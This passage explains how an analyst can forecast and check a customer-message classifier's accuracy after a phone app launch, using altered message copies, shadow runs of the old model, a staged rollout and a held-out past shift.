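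She can also check which messages the error comes from. If the classifier gets 609 of the 700 ordinary phone messages right, its accuracy on them is 87%, the same as on the altered copies. That means the copies were a good imitation and the whole error comes from the 300 messages about outages. If it gets only 560 of the 700 right, something is wrong with the copies or with the departments she expected. In that case, she can compare real phone messages with her copies to find what the rewriter missed.

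If she retrains the classifier before the release because of the forecast, she can't use the new classifier's accuracy to check the forecast for the old one. She can instead keep running the old one on the same messages, without acting on its answers, and score the forecast on those. This works for a classifier that picks a department but not for the chat assistant, because what customers write next depends on the replies they get.

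One launch also gives only one result, however many messages she counts. If the shop releases the app to 5% of its customers first, she gets an early score while she can still delay the rest. She can also test her method on a similar past shift, from when the shop first made its website work on phones, because the archive still has the messages from before and after. She can alter copies of the earlier messages, make a forecast and then check it against the later ones. She has to build the rewriter without looking at those later messages, though, and each time she adjusts it to fit them, the past shift becomes a weaker test. If the archive contains two such shifts, she should use one for adjustments and save the other to test the finished rewriter.
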